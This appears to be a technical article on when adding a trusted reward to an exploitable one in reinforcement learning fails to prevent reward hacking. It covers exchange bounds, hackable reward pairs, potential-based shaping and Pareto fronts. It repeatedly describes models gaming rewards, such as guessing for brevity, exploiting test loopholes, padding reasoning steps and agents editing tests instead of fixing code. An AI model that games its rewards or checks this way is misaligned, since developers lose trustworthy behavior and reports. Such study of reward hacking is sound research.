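# When adding a trusted reward to an exploitable one fails to protect behavior

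## Trusted rewards, exploitable rewards and the weighted sum

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behavior more frequent. The score is called the reward. Developers of language models rarely have one score that captures everything they want, so they add several together, and some are easier to game than others. Developers often hope that including a reliable score will discourage gaming, because a model that games one score should lose points on another. This sometimes works, but in other cases the model games a score anyway because it gains more reward than it loses. The outcome depends on how the rewards combine, what behaviors are open to the model, and what exactly the developers meant to protect.

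### Policies, rewards and returns

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the basic vocabulary, which comes from control problems, with a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F. A policy is the rule that gives each possible action its probability in each situation. A sensible policy turns the heater on whenever the room is below 70°F and off otherwise, while an untrained one switches it on and off at random. The reward is 1 at each step when the room is within two degrees of the target, and 0 otherwise. The return is the total reward over a whole run, and the expected return is the average return over all the runs the policy might produce. A thermostat that keeps the room in range for an average of 50 steps in a 60-step run has an expected return of 50. Training searches for policies with a higher expected return.

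For a language model, the situation is the prompt, the action is a complete response, and the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible response. A run usually ends after one response, in which case the expected return is the average reward per response. If a model earns 1 for each correct arithmetic answer and 0 for each wrong one, its expected return is the fraction it gets right.

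For arithmetic, a program can compute the reward by comparing the answer with a known solution. No such program exists for tact or clarity, so developers train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer. People read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. From many such choices, the reward model learns to give each response a score r. In the usual version, the predicted probability that people prefer response A to response B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If A scores one point above B, people should pick A about 73% of the time.

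Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on a reward of this kind. Lambert describes three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions, then collect human comparisons and fit a reward model to them, and finally use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more likely. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose method later models followed, used roughly 10,000 examples for the first step, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

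Most rewards, including reward models, are only stand-ins for what people want. Reward hacking is raising the reward used in training while the outcome its designers wanted gets worse. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. Language models do this too, for example by writing long, confident answers that score well but are no more helpful.

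### One number from two rewards

A trusted reward, written T, is one whose high values reliably mean the wanted behavior, even under strong optimization. An exploitable reward, written E, is one that some unwanted behavior can drive high. An exploit is a behavior that earns much E while losing T. The weighted sum pays

wT + (1 − w)E,

where w is a fixed weight between 0 and 1. Averages add, so a policy π has an expected return under the sum of wT(π) + (1 − w)E(π), where T(π) and E(π) are the average amounts of T and of E that it earns. Any pair of positive weights comes to the same thing as some w. Paying three parts T to one part E, for instance, ranks policies exactly as w = 0.75 does.

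Suppose a developer pays a question-answering model for correct answers (T) and for short ones (E). T is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and E runs from 0 for a very long response to 1 for a single word. The model can work a problem out at length, which gives the right answer 90% of the time and earns 0.2 for brevity. Or it can guess in one word, which is right 30% of the time and earns the full 1 for brevity. With equal weights, working the problem out averages 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. Guessing averages 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65. Training favors whatever scores higher, so the model learns to give short guesses. (The figures are illustrative, and real training runs on correctness and brevity add complications of their own.)

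T had the same weight as E in the sum, and every wrong guess reduced the reward from T. Guessing still raised the total, because it gives up 0.6 of T and gains 0.8 of E. When T's weight w is 0.6, working the problem out scores higher, at 0.62 against 0.58 for guessing. The formula doesn't mark T as the more important reward. The training algorithm receives only the total, in which a weighted point of brevity counts as much as a weighted point of correctness.

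Dropping E would remove the problem, but developers seldom can, because T usually covers too little. A correctness check, for example, gives the same score of 1 to a correct two-line solution and a correct twenty-page one. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* that one number can represent correctness, format, fluency, safety and user preference only if developers combine them in a weighted sum, and someone then has to set the weights by hand. Their examples include Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model whose developers added a length reward to the main reward with an explicit weight.

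*Train Long, Think Short* (2025) gives such a formula, with separate weights for correctness, length and format. Its length reward peaks at a target length and falls off on both sides, so a one-word guess does not earn the maximum, unlike in the example above. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* describes the same practice for a commercial chatbot, where the reward signals come from a variety of sources and their relative weighting shapes the behavior that training produces.

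Shen and colleagues warn that weighting a secondary reward term too heavily can displace the primary objective. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, ran into this problem with a small search agent. Correctness was one of five components in its reward, and the model could sacrifice it for points that were easier to get.

### Three meanings of protection

A developer who puts T into the sum wants it to protect the model's behavior, but that phrase can mean at least three things.

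- Floor: the trained policy earns at least a stated amount of T, such as 80% correct answers.
- Parity: the trained policy earns as much T as training on T alone would have given.
- No trade: whenever one policy earns a higher sum than another, it also earns at least as much T.

A method can meet one of these demands but not another. To illustrate this, we add two options to the example. The model can also write a concise worked answer that is nearly as accurate as the long one, or a rambling answer that is long and usually wrong.

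| Behavior | T | E | Sum at w = 0.5 | Sum at w = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long worked answer | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.865 |
| Concise worked answer | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.775 | 0.8425 |
| One-word guess | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.335 |
| Rambling answer | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.304 |

At w = 0.5, the concise worked answer now has the highest sum. A floor of 80% holds, but parity fails because training on correctness alone would have reached 90%. The no-trade condition also fails, since moving from the long worked answer to the concise one raises the sum and lowers T. Many developers would still be delighted with this outcome. Losing five points of accuracy is perhaps acceptable when the answers are a fraction of the length, and a developer who wanted only the floor still gets it.

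At w = 0.95 the long worked answer earns the highest sum and parity holds. The no-trade condition still fails, because a guess earns a higher sum than a ramble even though it is right slightly less often. This matters because training often doesn't find the best policy, which Skalse and colleagues give as a reason for a definition that compares every pair of policies and not only the best ones. A model that starts out rambling may shift to guessing, and if the developer stops training there, the model will be less accurate than it was at the start.

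Parity can also hold when the floor is not met. If the questions are so hard that training on T alone reaches only 60%, a model can match that score but not reach a floor of 80%. Because T(π) is an average, a model could also clear 80% by answering every easy question correctly and guessing on all the hard ones.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, set the floor at the score of a base policy, meaning some ordinary policy from before the optimization. They say reward hacking has occurred when a policy optimized for the stand-in reward does worse on the true reward than the base policy did. If the model in the example answered 50% of questions correctly before training, the concise worked answer passes this test and the one-word guess fails it.

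Unlike the other two, "no trade" is a relation between two rewards and doesn't depend on which policy training produces. It matches what Skalse and colleagues call an unhackable pair, meaning that no change of policy raises one reward while lowering the other. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values each room equally. Rewarding the robot for only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if it either cleans a room or leaves it. Rewarding it for the attic alone is hackable, because a robot that cleans just the attic then scores higher than one that cleans the other two rooms. The condition is very strict. If policies can act at random, two rewards meet it only when they rank all policies the same way or one of them is constant.

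### Trust as an assumption

All three demands depend on T being trustworthy under optimization pressure. People come to trust a reward by looking at ordinary behavior, but optimization tends to lead away from such behavior.

Laidlaw and colleagues show how wide the gap can be, using a traffic simulator where a few autonomous cars drive among human-driven ones. Average speed is a reasonable reward there because, in normal driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. When they trained a policy on average speed, the autonomous cars learned to block the highway on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward, negative total commute time, fell from about −2,280 under the base policy to about −57,380. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, so ordinary traffic would not have exposed the flaw.

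The same researchers ran a language-model experiment in which a large reward model served as the true reward and a smaller, less robust one served as its proxy. The large model was reliable enough for judging the smaller one's failures, but they did not train a policy on it for comparison because they found that enough optimization could hack it too.

Automatic correctness checks are more robust, but they have the same weakness in principle. Code can pass every available test and fail on inputs that the tests omit. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, call such responses accepted errors and work out when they come to dominate. Let p be the share of responses that the checker accepts, and q the share of those that are wrong. If the checker never rejects a correct response, true correctness is p(1 − q). When p rises from 60% to 80% and q rises from 10% to 40%, the reward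 increases by a third while correctness falls from 54% to 48%. Moya and colleagues also prove that nobody can detect this decline from the training record alone, however complete, if it contains no information about correctness beyond the checker's verdicts, because the record would look the same if every accepted answer were right. Detecting it requires an outside check, such as auditing a sample of accepted responses.

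The running example has a milder version of the problem. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a check on the final answer ignores the steps that led to it, which can encourage guessing. A blind guess on a true-or-false question is right half the time, and T gives each correct guess full reward. Whether T counts as trusted there depends on whether the developer wanted right answers or sound reasoning.

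Even a correctness check can be the exploitable reward, E. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combined a checker with a discriminator, a model that judges whether a response resembles human demonstrations. On one coding task, the policy easily learned hacked solutions that the checker scored highly, but the discriminator easily detected them, so the discriminator was the more trustworthy reward. When the researchers simply added the two rewards, a hacked solution could still earn a positive total.

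## How much of the trusted reward a weighted sum can give up

Even if T is completely reliable, the policy with the highest weighted sum may earn less T than a policy trained on T alone. This loss has a limit that depends on w and on how much E the policy gains in return.

### The exchange bound

Let π_T be the policy that earns the most T, and let π be the policy with the highest weighted sum. No policy has a higher sum than π, and that includes π_T:

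wT(π) + (1 − w)E(π) ≥ wT(π_T) + (1 − w)E(π_T).

Collecting the T terms on one side and the E terms on the other gives

w[T(π_T) − T(π)] ≤ (1 − w)[E(π) − E(π_T)].

The left bracket is the T that π loses against the best policy for T, and the right bracket is the E that it gains. Dividing by w gives the bound:

T lost ≤ ((1 − w)/w) × E gained.

A one-point gain in E can make up for a loss of at most (1 − w)/w points of T. At w = 0.5 this limit is 1, so equal weights could favor guessing in the question-answering example, where guessing gained 0.8 points of E and lost 0.6 points of T. At w = 0.6 the limit is 2/3, so the same gain in E makes up for a loss of only about 0.53 points of T, and guessing can't be the best policy. At w = 0.9 the limit is 1/9.

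Real training usually stops before it reaches the maximum. If the final policy's sum is g below the highest possible one, the same steps give

T lost ≤ ((1 − w)/w) × E gained + g/w.

At w = 0.95, a model stuck on one-word guesses is 0.53 short of the long worked answer's sum. The E term is 0.042 and the g term is 0.558, which add up to the 0.6 of accuracy the model has lost, so nearly all of the loss comes from unfinished training. A developer who looked only at the accuracy might raise w again, but that won't help much if the search hasn't found the worked answer.

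Before training, nobody knows how much E the policy will gain. But suppose E can differ by at most R between any two policies, and the developer will tolerate a loss of ε in T. With training run to the maximum, it is enough that

((1 − w)/w) × R ≤ ε, which rearranges to w ≥ R/(R + ε).

Without further knowledge of the available behaviors, no smaller weight is safe. At any lower w, (1 − w)R is greater than wε, so a behavior that gains the full R of E and loses slightly more than ε of T can still have the higher sum. If training may stop g short of the maximum sum, the required weight rises to (R + g)/(R + ε). This reaches 1 when g equals ε, and no weight is enough if g is larger.

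| Range of E (R) | Weight needed for ε = 0.05 | Weight needed for ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.952 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.9995 | 0.9999 |

### Better exploits and longer tasks

The hard part of using this formula is knowing R. Suppose w = 0.9 and an honest policy earns T = 1 and E = 0, for a sum of 0.9. An exploit that earns T = 0 and E = 5 has a sum of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so it loses. If it earns E = 10 instead, its sum is 1.0 and it wins. The break-even point is E = 9. A developer who knew only the weaker exploit could reasonably think the weight was safe, but it would fail as soon as training found the stronger one.

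Reinforcement learning is good at finding such exploits. Skalse and colleagues describe a simulated running robot that discovered a cartwheel, which scored so far above earlier behavior that it broke the simulator. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) trained models on a coding reward with three known loopholes in its tests. When the researchers blocked some of the loopholes, the models switched to those that still earned reward. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two sibling models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on identical tasks and found substantially more reward hacking in R1-Zero, the one trained with reinforcement learning. None of this work measured R for a weighted sum, but it suggests that R should cover more than the exploits a developer has already seen.

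R can also grow when the task gets longer, even without a new kind of exploit. Suppose an agent earns T = 1 once, for finishing a job, and 0.1 of E for every tool call. At w = 0.9, an agent that makes 50 pointless calls and never finishes has a sum of 0.5. If the time limit allows 100 calls, its sum can reach 1.0, which is more than the 0.9 it would get for finishing the job without any calls. This happens because the agent receives T only once but E at every step. If T also accumulated, a longer task would increase the amount of T the agent could lose as well.

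Many training methods discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives k steps later by γ^k, with γ slightly below 1. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives the standard limit on the total, which is R_max/(1 − γ) for a reward of at most R_max per step. With γ = 0.99, an E between 0 and 1 at each step can therefore add up to anything from 0 to 100. By the table above, a developer who tolerates a loss of 0.05 in T would then need a weight of 0.9995. Some learned rewards may have errors with no upper limit, in which case no weight below 1 gives a guarantee. The same problem affects KL penalties, which reduce the reward for moving away from the reference model.

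Language models do exploit accumulation. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) added up scores for individual reasoning steps and found that a model could reach a very high return by repeating unnecessary steps. It tried two remedies. One caps high step scores, so that most steps get zero and poor ones get a negative score. The other rewards the difference between the scores of neighboring steps, so that most of the terms cancel in the total. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), which trained computer-use agents on tasks of up to 50 steps, gave each tool-use bonus only once per run. According to *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), one-time bonuses avoid accumulation but can still change which run scores higher, so they reduce R without making it zero.

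### Hackable pairs of rewards

The exchange bound limits the size of the loss. The no-trade condition is stricter and requires that a policy with a higher sum never earn less T. Skalse and colleagues showed that two rewards can rarely meet this condition.

Their definition is as follows. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be a policy's expected returns under two rewards. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies and an environment, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

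J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Otherwise the pair is unhackable. Two rewards are equivalent on the set if they rank its policies in the same order, and a reward is trivial if every policy in the set earns the same amount of it.

Their Theorem 1 covers environments with finitely many states and actions. If a set of policies contains an open set, then any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on the full set are also equivalent on it. Roughly, a set contains an open set if it includes some policy along with every small change to that policy's action probabilities. This is true of the set of all policies and of the set of all policies within some small distance of the best score, so the result still holds when bad policies are ignored.

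The reason is that expected return is linear in how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. Writing F(s, a) for the expected number of times it takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted,

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a),

where R(s, a) is here the reward for that action and the sum runs over all states and actions. Each reward therefore has one uphill direction in the space of visit counts, and that direction is the same everywhere. If two rewards have different uphill directions, some small step goes up for one and down for the other. An open set always leaves room to take that step.

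For a language model answering a single prompt, the visit counts are just the probabilities of the responses. Suppose it can refuse, give a rough answer or give a careful one. These earn 0, 0.5 and 1 of T, and their weighted sums are 0, 0.75 and 0.9, so both scores put the three responses in the same order. Now compare two policies:

- Giving the careful answer 60% of the time and refusing otherwise earns 0.6 of T and a sum of 0.54.
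- Always giving the rough answer earns 0.5 of T and a sum of 0.75.

Switching from the mixture to the rough answer raises the sum and lowers T. To rule out every such reversal, the rough answer's sum would have to be exactly 0.45, halfway between the other two, as its T is. The sum and T must match in the relative spacing of individual responses as well as their order.

We can now apply the theorem to the pair formed by T and the weighted sum. Leave aside the cases where T or the sum is the same for every policy. If the pair is unhackable, the two are equivalent, and because both are linear the sum must equal aT + b for some positive a and some constant b. Solving wT + (1 − w)E = aT + b for E gives

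E = [(a − w)T + b]/(1 − w).

So E must be a constant or a rescaled copy of T. But a developer who adds E to capture something T leaves out, such as brevity, wants an E that T doesn't determine, and the pair is then hackable at every weight below 1, including 0.9999. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) similarly applies the theorem to combined objectives to show that a single reward generally can't reproduce rules such as strict priority.

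*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same theorem by comparing the directions in which small policy changes raise each return. It also corrects a companion result by Skalse and colleagues, which stated that for any finite set of policies with at least two different visit counts, every reward has a non-trivial, non-equivalent partner with which it is unhackable. The result also requires that the visit counts do not all lie on one line. Neural networks fall somewhere between finite sets and open ones. They can represent infinitely many policies, but a network with far fewer parameters than there are prompts and responses can't make every small change independently, so the open-set theorem doesn't strictly apply to it. Skalse and colleagues give examples of infinite sets without open subsets, only some of which allow unhackable pairs.

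### What a hackable pair leaves open

The theorem shows that at least one switch from one policy to another raises the sum but lowers T. It doesn't show that training will lead to such a switch, or that the policy with the highest sum will have low T. In the question-answering example with w = 0.95, T and the sum are hackable, yet the policy with the highest sum is also the most accurate. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They add that their definition counts harmless cases, such as a complicated behavior with high true reward and low proxy reward that training would never reach.

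Laidlaw and colleagues consider the condition clearly too restrictive. Their own definition compares a trained policy with a base policy and requires only that the stand-in reward correlate with the true one on the base policy's behavior. This is a more realistic description of how people choose rewards, but it does not provide the guarantee, because the correlation can break down during training.

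Another option is to keep comparing every pair of policies but ignore small losses in T, a relaxation that Skalse and colleagues suggest. The derivation of the exchange bound used only the fact that π has at least as high a sum as π_T, so the bound holds for any two policies where one has at least as high a sum as the other. With w at or above R/(R + ε), any move that raises the sum lowers T by at most ε. A long run of such moves also lowers T by at most ε in total, because the bound applies directly to the first and last policies.

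### Bounded rewards and gaps

If E is limited, a high enough w is therefore sufficient for protection, but the formula covers the worst case and can require a weight so high that E has little effect. In the question-answering example, E has a range of 1, so holding the loss to 0.05 requires a weight of about 0.952. At that weight the model writes long answers, and the developer gets almost no benefit from including brevity. Someone who knew all four behaviors in advance could choose any weight from about 0.36 to 0.90. The highest sum would then go to the concise worked answer, which loses exactly 0.05 of T. The shape of the Pareto front determines how wide the range is between weights too low to be safe and weights too high for E to be useful.

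Protection is cheaper when T has a gap. Suppose every unacceptable response earns at least Δ less T than the best response to the same prompt. Replacing an unacceptable response with the best one then gains at least wΔ and gives up at most (1 − w)R, so the replacement raises the sum whenever

w > R/(R + Δ).

A policy with the highest sum then never gives an unacceptable response, whereas without a gap the formula only keeps the loss small. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and E has a range of 1, any weight above 0.5 is enough, provided the model can give a correct answer. Otherwise, T is 0 for every response and E alone determines which response has the highest sum. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same reasoning in a proof about strict priority, where a penalty larger than all the secondary reward in a run stops that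 reward from reversing the order.

Many trusted rewards have no such gap. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) considers an agent that has to reach a target by a short path while staying out of an unsafe region. The risk is the portion of the path inside that region, which can be arbitrarily small. Minimizing a fixed weighted sum of risk and path length produces a route through the unsafe region, because the shorter distance outweighs the added risk. Minimizing risk first and length second produces a route that avoids the region entirely.

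### Potential-based shaping

There is also a kind of added reward that is safe at every positive weight on T. Developers often add rewards only to speed up learning, by rewarding progress before the task is finished. This practice, called reward shaping, can go badly wrong. The lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes an account of an early experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated bicycle for moving toward a goal but did not penalize it for moving away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters.

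In Klassen's simplified version, each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and a move in the right direction adds a bonus of 3. Going forward then gives 2 and going back gives −1, so every round trip nets 1 and the bicycle can repeat it forever. Subtracting 3 for each move back fixes this, because a round trip then gives 2 − 4 = −2, the same as without the bonus.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, made this remedy general. The developer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, that gives each state a number, such as an estimate of how close it is to the goal. A move from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

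F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

To see that the extra rewards cancel, take a run of three moves through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. After discounting, they add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Every intermediate term appears once with a plus and once with a minus. A run of N moves leaves γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) in the same way. If the potential is zero wherever a run ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the policy has no influence over where it starts. (In a task that never ends, the last term shrinks to nothing as long as γ is below 1 and Φ has a limit.)

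Every policy therefore earns the same total from F. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) states that F shifts every policy's expected return by the average starting potential. If F replaces E in the weighted sum, then R is 0 and the exchange bound allows no loss of T. F is also trivial in Skalse and colleagues' sense, so T and the sum rank all policies the same way, and even the no-trade condition holds.

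The condition on end states is easy to overlook. Grześ gives an example with two possible endings, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The shaped rewards for entering them are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the ending with no reward gets the larger shaped reward whenever γ is above 10/99. Setting the potential to zero at the end of every run, including runs that stop only because time is up, removes the error.

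Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any added reward of another form may change the best policy unless the developer can assume more about the environment. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that other forms can still be safe in particular settings, though none is safe in every environment.

Some recent language-model methods use this structure. *TRACE* (2026) trains search agents with a reward for each action, based on how much the action changes the probability a frozen model gives the correct answer. Much of this reward cancels across redundant tool calls, so an agent can't earn more by repeating them. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves a version of the theorem for language-model agents with a fixed number of steps, and proves that bonuses for particular patterns of action can change which policy is best. Its experiments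 set the potential to zero everywhere and reward only the final result.

The cancellation also means potential-based shaping can't add a new preference. *Length Value Model* (2026) proposes a potential based on how much longer a response is likely to run. This potential gives feedback about length at every token, but it doesn't make a short finished answer worth more than a long one. A developer who wants shorter answers at the same level of correctness still needs a reward that differs between short and long answers, which makes R positive again.

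The proof also assumes a fixed potential, while developers often keep updating a learned one as the policy changes. Bahrpeyma explains that the terms still cancel if each move uses the potential in force when it leaves one state and the potential in force when it reaches the next. Mixing an old departure value with a recalculated arrival value breaks the cancellation. If the potential depends on the learner's own internal estimates, the result applies to a larger problem that includes those estimates, not to the original task. Even a fixed potential affects training. Bahrpeyma cites experiments with neural networks in which adding a constant to the potential measurably improved learning, although in theory the constant doesn't change which policy is best.

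## Which policies a weighted sum can select

If one weight produces blind guessing and a slightly higher one produces endless working, there may be no weight that produces a compromise. Whether such a weight exists depends on the shape that the available policies form on a graph of T against E.

### Sliding a line across the policies

If we plot each policy as a point, with T on the horizontal axis and E on the vertical one, all points with the same weighted sum c lie on the line wT + (1 − w)E = c, whose slope is −w/(1 − w). Raising c moves the line up and to the right without changing its slope. The policy with the highest sum is the last point the line touches as it moves outward. A larger w makes the line steeper, which favors points further to the right, where T is high.

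Suppose a question-answering model can follow one of three policies on a set of hard problems. It can work out every problem in full (A), write a short sketch (B) or guess in one word (C).

| Policy | T | E | Sum at w = 0.50 | Sum at w = 0.55 | Sum at w = 0.56 | Sum at w = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.560 | 0.600 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.525 | 0.528 | 0.528 | 0.530 |
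| C | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.600 | 0.560 | 0.552 | 0.520 |

B is on the Pareto front, because A has less E and C has less T. But B beats A only when w is below 0.526, and it beats C only when w is above 0.588, so no weight selects it. The choice jumps between A and C at w = 5/9, or about 0.556. Just above that weight T is 1, and just below it T is 0.2. (The exchange bound allows a loss of exactly 0.8 there, so this is as bad as it can get for a gain of 1 in E.)

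On the graph, the straight line from A to C passes above B. At T = 0.55, that line is at E = 0.5625 and B is at 0.5. Whatever its tilt, the sliding line therefore passes B before it has passed both A and C. In the earlier example, by contrast, the concise worked answer lay far outside the line joining its neighbors, so a wide range of weights selected it.

### Mixing policies

If the model can choose at random, following A 43.75% of the time and C otherwise, it averages 0.55 of T and 0.5625 of E, which is the same T as B and more E. Changing the probabilities gives every other point on the segment from A to C. B is therefore no longer on the Pareto front, and a weighted sum that does not select B no longer misses anything on the front.

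A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the achievable points form a convex set when policies may randomize, at least in tasks with finitely many states and actions and discounted rewards. They also proved that every policy on the front then maximizes some weighted sum. This follows because every point on the edge of a convex set lies on a straight line that has the entire set on one side, and the slope of that line gives the weight.

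The reverse is easier to prove and doesn't require convexity. If both weights are positive, the policy with the highest sum is on the front, because any policy with more of one reward and no less of the other would have a higher sum. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves both directions and gives an example where the first fails for deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state.

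Convexity is obvious for a model that gives one response to one prompt, because mixing two policies just averages their response probabilities. It is harder to establish for longer tasks. An agent could toss a coin at the start and follow one of two policies for the whole run, but it would have to remember the result, and in Lu and colleagues' setting the action probabilities depend only on the current state. Averaging two policies' probabilities in each state doesn't usually average their returns.

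A coding agent first decides whether to run the tests. If it runs them, they fail, and it either fixes the code or edits the tests. One policy always runs the tests and always fixes the code. Another runs the tests a quarter of the time and, when it does, always edits them. An agent that chooses between these policies by tossing a fair coin at the start of each task runs the tests 62.5% of the time. It fixes the code in 50% of all tasks and edits the tests in 12.5%. An agent that instead averages the two policies' probabilities at each decision also runs the tests 62.5% of the time, but it then splits evenly between fixing and editing, so it fixes the code in only 31.25% of tasks.

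The way around this is to average the visit frequencies F(s, a), because expected return is linear in them, as in the theorem on hackable pairs. The coin-tossing agent's frequencies are the average of the two policies' frequencies, so its returns are the average too. A policy without memory can reproduce them by choosing each action with probability

π(a | s) = F(s, a) / Σ F(s, a′),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ in that state. In the example, the agent should run the tests 62.5% of the time and, once it has run them, fix the code with probability 0.5/0.625 = 80%. This gives the same frequencies as the coin toss, and therefore the same T and the same E.

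*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the match between policies and visit frequencies as one-to-one on the states an agent can reach. Lu and colleagues trace the result that these frequencies are convex to work by Kallenberg in 1983. They write that researchers nevertheless believed for more than a decade that the achievable returns had irregular shapes, and that this was the main reason for thinking weighted sums couldn't find every policy on the front.

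The mixture of A and C beats B on average, but a developer might still want B. A model following B always writes a sketch, while a model following the mixture guesses blindly more than half the time. The averages T and E don't reflect that difference.

### Flat edges and sudden jumps

With randomization, every point on the front maximizes the sum at some weight, but no weight singles out a particular mixture. At w = 5/9, A, C and every mixture of the two maximize the sum, so training could end at any T from 0.2 to 1. Suppose the developer wants T to be at least 0.8 and E to be as high as possible. The right policy follows A 75% of the time and C 25%, which earns T = 0.8 and E = 0.25. No weight makes it the only best policy. At 0.55 the best policy is pure C, at 0.56 it is pure A, and at 5/9 the mixture ties with both.

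The Pareto front normally has flat edges. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that, for tasks with long-run average costs, the front consists of flat pieces on the boundary of a polytope, a shape with flat faces and sharp corners. According to *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (2026), the corners correspond to deterministic policies.

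Lu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two states, two actions in each and two rewards. Starting from the first state, the four deterministic policies have returns of (4, 8.5), (6.5, 8), (10, 2.5) and (12.5, 2). The weighted sum selects the first policy when the weight on the first reward is below 1/6, the second between 1/6 and 1/2, and the fourth above 1/2. Like B, the third is never selected, even though no other deterministic policy beats it on both rewards. As the weight passes 1/2, the return on the second reward drops from 8 to 2. Mixtures of deterministic policies make up almost all of the front, but almost every weight selects a deterministic policy.

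Knowing the exact weight would not help much. Lu and colleagues point out that a tiny change to the weight leads back to a corner, and that even with the exact weight, a training algorithm would return an arbitrary policy from the edge. Training also uses estimated returns, and small errors in the estimates tilt the edge itself. In their two-state problem, the estimates from a network trained without any correction fluctuated around the corners.

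The proposed remedy is to add a bonus for randomness, which curves the flat edges outward. Each weight then has exactly one best result, which changes continuously with the weight. On four simulated robot-control tasks, training with the bonus reached higher returns than earlier weighted-sum methods. The bonus also changes the problem being solved, and on one of the robots a large bonus lowered the final performance.

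A KL penalty does the same for language models. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, give the solution for a single decision. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy gives each response y a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) × exp[(wT(y) + (1 − w)E(y))/β],

where π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference model. To see the effect, leave B out and suppose that the reference model is equally likely to respond in A's way or in C's. The average T of the best policy is then as follows.

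| w | No penalty | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

With the penalty, T changes continuously with w instead of jumping. When the penalty is weak, T still changes so steeply that moving w by 0.01 raises it from 0.42 to 0.75. When the penalty is strong, the weight is easy to adjust, but the model still guesses almost a third of the time at w = 0.6, because the penalty keeps it near a reference model that guesses half the time.

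Jiang and colleagues derive how fast the result moves along the front as the weight changes. Apart from a factor that varies little, this speed equals the variance of T − E across the policy's responses, divided by β. The result therefore moves fastest when the model is split between responses that earn mostly T and responses that earn mostly E, which is also when a developer most needs fine control. Jiang and colleagues tried 16 evenly spaced weights on a benchmark where an agent trades treasure value against travel time, and the largest gap between neighboring results was about 17 times the smallest. When they spaced the weights according to this speed instead, the ratio fell to 1.45.

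They found the same unevenness in a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which they trained to summarize Reddit posts using a quality reward, a factual faithfulness reward and a KL penalty. With evenly spaced weights, the largest gap was about six times the smallest. Their method reduced this ratio to about three on average, though it varied a lot between test batches.

### Where dents remain

The convexity result assumes that the model can carry out any mixture of policies. Two common situations break this assumption.

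One is determinism. Lu and colleagues note that most reinforcement learning algorithms favor deterministic policies. This is harmless with a single reward, because at least one deterministic policy is always among the best. With two rewards, allowing only deterministic policies leaves only isolated points, such as A, B and C. A language model becomes deterministic if it always outputs the most probable next token.

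This probably matters less for language models than it sounds. A deterministic model can still work out some problems in full and guess on others. If T and E are averages over thousands of prompts, mixing the two behaviors this way fills in most of the segment between A and C. Dents matter more when a task has only a few distinct situations, or when the model can't tell the prompts apart.

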